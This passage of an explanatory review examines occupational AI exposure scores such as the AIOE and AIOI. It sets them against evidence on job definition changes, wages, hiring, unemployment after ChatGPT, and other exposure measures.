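The high correlation probably has two causes. First, the respondents gave many of the applications similar profiles, with strong links to cognitive abilities and weak links to physical ones. Second, occupations that require one cognitive ability tend to require others too. A job that requires a lot of deductive reasoning usually requires a lot of reading and not much heavy lifting, so even if two applications relate to different cognitive abilities, the same jobs will often score high on both.

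The matrix can still separate some applications, such as image generation and language modelling. *Occupational Heterogeneity in Exposure to Generative AI* (Felten, Raj and Seamans, 2023) scores the two separately, and *Occupational Exposure to AI* (Seamans, 2024), a set of conference slides, compares their rankings. Interior designers, architects and chemical engineers rank highest for image generation, and none of its top 20 occupations is in the top 20 for language modelling. The industry rankings differ less, with 11 industries in both top 20s, including legal services, accounting and software publishing.

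The two scores also differ in how they relate to the share of women among a college subject's graduates. In the Federal Reserve's *Educational Exposure to Generative Artificial Intelligence, Accessible Data* (2025), the trend line for image generation falls from about 1.1 standard deviations above the mean in subjects where 10 percent of graduates are women to 1.5 below it in subjects where 95 percent are. The line for language modelling is almost flat, rising from −0.1 to 0.1.

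The matrix contains information about different kinds of AI, but adding the ten applications together with equal weights removes most of it. The total is very close to a score for language modelling alone. If a researcher found that employment had fallen in occupations with high AIOE scores, they could not tell from the scores whether the cause was language models, another kind of AI, or something else that office jobs have in common.

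## What employment, wage and hiring data show about the scores

Before publishing the 2018 scores, Felten, Raj and Seamans looked for outside evidence that they had picked the right occupations. They compared each occupation's score with the US Bureau of Labor Statistics' plans to revise its official occupation definitions, which it had last revised in 2010. They reasoned that the Bureau would be more likely to rewrite a definition if AI had since changed what people in that occupation do.

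### The check against new job definitions

In the 2017 draft, the correlation between an occupation's score and a planned new definition is 0.0735, with a p-value of 0.0412. If there were no relationship, chance would produce a correlation at least this strong about 4 percent of the time. The scores account for about 0.5 percent of the variation, which is the square of the correlation. The 2018 revision in the draft is probably the update that the published abstract describes as scheduled in 2016, because according to the draft the Bureau chose in 2016 which occupations to redefine.

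The correlation of 0.0735 is weak. Felten and colleagues thought its size was hard to interpret because the scores have arbitrary units, but a correlation doesn't depend on units. It is low partly because an occupation either gets a new definition or doesn't, and a correlation with a yes-or-no outcome can't come close to 1 if few of the answers are yes. If the Bureau planned to redefine one occupation in ten, for example, a correlation of 0.0735 would mean that those occupations scored about a quarter of a standard deviation above the rest. That is a real difference, but it wouldn't help much in predicting which definitions would change.

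The Bureau planned new definitions for three of the ten highest-scoring occupations (airline pilots, commercial pilots and surgeons) and none of the ten lowest. This is weak evidence of a link with the scores, because three occupations picked at random from those 20 would all be in the top ten about one time in ten, and two of these three are pilots.

The Bureau can also redefine an occupation for reasons unrelated to AI, such as to split off a speciality or clarify the wording. A job that involves many abilities may have more in its definition to revise, and the 2018 formula gives such jobs high scores regardless of progress in AI. Felten and colleagues could have tested this by giving every AI application the same slope and checking whether the correlation fell. The draft does not include this comparison, so the result only weakly supports the scores as a whole and provides almost no support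 for the part that measures AI progress.

### Wages and employment

Felten and colleagues also compared the scores with changes in employment and wages from 2010 to 2016. They found no significant correlation with employment and a correlation of −0.1682 with wages. They suggested that AI might be holding down pay in affected occupations, but cautioned against reading too much into this. The draft refers to "annual wages", which presumably means the change in wages. A correlation with the level of pay would almost certainly have been positive, because surgeons and pilots ranked at the top and housekeepers near the bottom.

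The wage correlation accounts for about 3 percent of the variation. It is not adjusted for anything else that affected well-paid and badly paid jobs differently. For example, many US states raised their minimum wages in those years, which would have helped housekeepers and dining-room helpers but not pilots. That alone would make the correlation negative.

In their 2019 paper, Felten and colleagues used the AIOI and reported that affected occupations had a small average increase in wages and no change in employment. The wage increase came mainly from occupations that require more software skills. Among higher-income occupations, higher AIOI scores were associated with growth in both wages and employment. They concluded that workers may need complementary skills to benefit from AI, and that AI could widen the gap between high- and low-paid work.

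The two papers used the same AI progress data but different matrices, and the 2019 analysis also separated occupations by income and software requirements. Either change could have reversed the sign. Neither paper showed an effect on total employment.

### Hiring in exposed workplaces

In *Artificial Intelligence and Jobs* (2022), Daron Acemoglu, David Autor, Jonathon Hazell and Pascual Restrepo looked at individual workplaces. They cite the 2018 paper but use the 2019 AIOI scores, so their results do not test the 2018 ranking, which has pilots and physicists at the top.

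Their data cover nearly all US job vacancies posted online from 2010 to 2018. They treated each firm's vacancies within a local labour market as one establishment, and calculated its exposure from the occupations it advertised in 2010–2012. They then measured how its vacancies had changed by 2016–2018. The earlier mix of jobs matters because a firm that adopts AI may start advertising different jobs. They left out the information sector and professional and business services, where many firms sell AI.

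Acemoglu and colleagues counted a vacancy as an AI vacancy if it asked for a skill such as machine learning or computer vision. They repeated the analysis with Michael Webb's exposure measure, which compares job descriptions with the text of AI patents, and with the machine-learning rubric of Brynjolfsson, Mitchell and Rock. The table shows the percentage change in vacancies associated with one standard deviation more exposure, which is roughly the difference between finance and mining. Standard errors are in brackets.

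| Exposure measure | AI vacancies | Non-AI vacancies | Non-AI vacancies, comparing establishments of the same firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIOI | +16.0 (1.7) | −13.8 (4.2) | −4.8 (1.4) |
| Webb's patent measure | +6.6 (1.1) | −17.2 (3.7) | −2.2 (0.9) |
| Machine-learning rubric | +3.8 (1.2) | +7.0 (3.1) | +1.0 (1.2) |

The percentages are approximate because many establishments had no AI vacancies at the start. Still, the first column is the best evidence that the AIOI relates to something real. Companies with many workers in high-scoring occupations later looked for more AI specialists. The pattern held when Acemoglu and colleagues compared only establishments in the same industry or the same firm.

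More exposed establishments also dropped more of the skills they used to ask for in advertisements for non-AI jobs, and added more new ones. Among establishments of the same firm, exposure was no longer linked to adding new skills.

The fall in non-AI hiring is harder to interpret. Its timing fits an AI explanation. Non-AI hiring had no clear relationship with the AIOI in 2010–2014, but it fell by about 12 percent per standard deviation in 2014–2018, when AI vacancies were rising quickly. Allowing for exposure to ordinary software made little difference. But the estimate shrinks from 12 to 8 percent when the comparison is within industries and leaves out establishments that had stopped advertising by 2016–2018. Some of those may have dropped out of the data without closing or cutting jobs. Acemoglu and colleagues also converted the vacancies into an estimate of employment, which was 7.2 percent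 lower per standard deviation of exposure. With a standard error of 4.7, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 16 percent lower to 2 percent higher.

The machine-learning rubric gives the opposite sign from the other two measures, so a reader who trusted it would not conclude that AI had reduced hiring. Acemoglu and colleagues put less weight on the rubric because it covers what machine learning might soon do, while the other two cover what AI could already do. That reason is sensible, but they also preferred the other two because those better predicted AI vacancies.

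Acemoglu and colleagues found no effect on employment across whole industries and occupations, and they concluded that AI use was still too limited to be detectable in totals. They also reported no effect on occupational wages, but their table is less clear. With the AIOI, the estimate for wage growth in 2010–2018 is −0.17 (standard error 0.06), which is statistically significant by the usual standard but probably means a difference of less than 0.2 percent. There is no similar result with the other two measures.

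The same 2019 scores went with slightly higher wages in one study and slightly lower wages in another. Acemoglu and colleagues compared occupations only with others in the same broad family, which may explain the difference. Their table also shows that employment grew significantly faster in occupations with high AIOI scores in 2007–2010, before AI hiring took off. Exposed occupations were evidently already following a different trend for reasons that had little to do with AI, so such small effects call for caution.

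### Evidence from 23 countries

Georgieff and Hyee also cite the 2018 paper and use the 2019 matrix. They replaced O*NET's ratings with an international survey of what workers do, so that cleaners in Finland could have a different score from cleaners in Lithuania. The survey covered only 35 of the 52 abilities, and the other 17 were all physical, sensory or related to controlling movement.

Georgieff and Hyee found no clear relationship between exposure to AI and employment growth from 2012 to 2019. Among occupations in which people use computers a lot, the more exposed ones grew faster. Among occupations with little computer use, there were signs that average working hours grew more slowly in the more exposed ones. They suggest that workers with good digital skills can use AI effectively and move on to tasks it can't do.

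This resembles the 2019 finding about software skills but doesn't independently confirm it, because both studies use the same matrix and AI progress scores. The exposed jobs with heavy computer use may have been mostly professional jobs that would have grown anyway.

### Exposure is not adoption

The scores in these studies don't measure whether anyone used AI at work, which economists call adoption. An occupation can be highly exposed for years before employers buy any AI. Job advertisements are a closer measure of adoption, but Georgieff and Hyee point out that they miss much of it. For example, an insurance company that automates part of its clerks' work would hire AI specialists, not clerks with AI skills, or it might leave the whole project to an outside supplier. They found that more exposed sectors in Britain and the United States generally had a larger rise in advertisements listing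 AI skills. But the advertisements showed little sign of AI in education, public administration and real estate, which were also highly exposed.

Results can reverse depending on whether a study measures exposure to AI or adoption of it. Acemoglu and colleagues found that exposed establishments cut their non-AI hiring, but that establishments with more AI vacancies tended to hire more people overall, probably because growing companies have money to try new technology. Researchers who study adopters may therefore attribute growth to AI when the growth came first. In studies of exposed workplaces, an apparent effect of AI may come from something else that office-based employers have in common.

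Records of how people use AI systems have different gaps. Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi (2026), in *Who Counts as Exposed?*, matched job tasks to data that Anthropic, an AI company, published on the use of its model Claude. Only 7.6 percent of the matched tasks had a usage score above zero. They explain that a zero could mean that AI can't help with a task, that employers have been slow to adopt AI, or that people use another company's product. Anthropic's usage scores also depend partly on exposure ratings from an earlier study. If that study rated a task as not exposed, the task gets a score of zero however often people use Claude for it.

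### Unemployment after ChatGPT

The employment studies above end before the release of ChatGPT. In *AI and Jobs: The Final Word (Until the Next One)* (2025), Sarah Eckhardt and Nathan Goldschlag of the Economic Innovation Group, a US policy research organisation, used the AIOE to look for job losses after that date. They divided occupations into five groups by AIOE score and tracked the workers in each using the Current Population Survey, the official US household survey of employment.

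Between 2022 and early 2025, unemployment rose by 0.30 percentage points in the most exposed group and by 0.94 points in the least exposed. The most exposed workers were also the least likely to leave the labour force. They were no more likely than in mid-2022 to change occupation, and less likely than in 2018 to move to a less exposed one. Unemployment was rising among young workers and recent graduates whether or not their occupations were exposed.

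These results make large job losses in exposed occupations before 2025 unlikely, but they can't rule out smaller ones. Eckhardt and Goldschlag stress that highly exposed workers are better educated and better paid than others, and less often unemployed to begin with. Their unemployment might have risen even less without AI. The data also leave out unemployed people who have never had a job, because they have no occupation to score. Eckhardt and Goldschlag say this group is less than 1 percent of people aged 22 to 27, but a fall in entry-level hiring would affect them most directly.

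There was also little AI adoption to detect. About 9 percent of US businesses told the Census Bureau in mid-2025 that they used AI to produce goods or services. Fortune reported in December 2026 that the bureau's figure had reached about a quarter, though the two figures may come from different survey questions. Findings from early 2025 are therefore a poor guide to conditions at the end of 2026.

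In a 2025 review, however, del Rio-Chanona and colleagues cite research from the same period in which US companies that adopted AI reduced their hiring of people aged 22 to 25 by 13 percent. They also cite Danish research that found effects of less than 1 percent. The US decline could occur while overall unemployment in exposed occupations stays flat, because new hires are a small part of any occupation.

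### How closely the measures agree

Eckhardt and Goldschlag repeated their analysis with four other exposure scores and got broadly similar results. Unlike the AIOE, though, two measures built partly with language models showed a small difference in unemployment, which rose by about 0.2 and 0.3 percentage points more among the most exposed workers than among everyone else.

Eloundou and colleagues designed the first of these measures, which scores an occupation by how many of its tasks a language model could help people finish in half the time. GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI, rated the tasks in 2023. Yu (2026), in *Dull, Dirty, Dangerous?*, found a correlation of 0.833 between this measure and the AIOE across 780 occupations. That is high given how differently the AIOE was built, from online workers' judgments of abilities, made before ChatGPT.

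The two measures agree partly because both rely on O*NET. *Indexing the Impact of AI within the O*NET System* (Putka, Voss and Lewis, 2026) reviewed 19 major studies of AI's effect on work and found that 16 used O*NET data. If O*NET describes a job badly, most of the available measures will probably be wrong about it in the same way.

The correlation of 0.833 between the AIOE and the language-model measure leaves about 30 percent of the variation unshared, which is enough to change a conclusion. Yu compared both measures with an index of how dull, dirty or dangerous each occupation is. Occupations more exposed to AI by either measure had better conditions. After Yu controlled for physical demands, wages and the preparation a job requires, the relationship remained clear for the AIOE but not for the language-model measure.

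Some of these differences come from decisions that data can't settle. Mouchel and colleagues had seven language models rate 18,796 tasks and compared the results with Eloundou and colleagues' measure. Most of the difference came from tasks that AI could speed up only with extra software that doesn't exist yet. The new index had fewer exposed workers than the older measure when these tasks counted as half exposed, and more when they counted as not exposed. The AIOE's loosely worded survey left this decision to each respondent.

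The startup-based measure in the version of *Follow the money* published in June 2026 takes commercial interest into account. Fenoaltea and colleagues used a language model to match short O*NET job descriptions with the products of AI startups funded by Y Combinator, a US startup investor. An occupation's score depends on how many startups match it. Lawyers and database administrators have nearly the same AIOE because both jobs require a lot of reasoning and organising information. On the startup measure, which runs from 0 to 1, database administrators score about 0.8 and lawyers about 0.05.

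Fenoaltea and colleagues attribute the gap largely to the ethical and technical difficulty of automating legal work. Their index shows where one investor expects to find customers. They say it doesn't measure current or future adoption, and a lawyer who drafts contracts with a general-purpose chatbot wouldn't affect it. In jobs like this, with a high AIOE and a low startup score, they expect AI mostly to help people with secondary tasks. They found some support for this in a separate measure of how well AI complements each occupation, but that measure is also built from job descriptions and doesn't record what happened to the workers.
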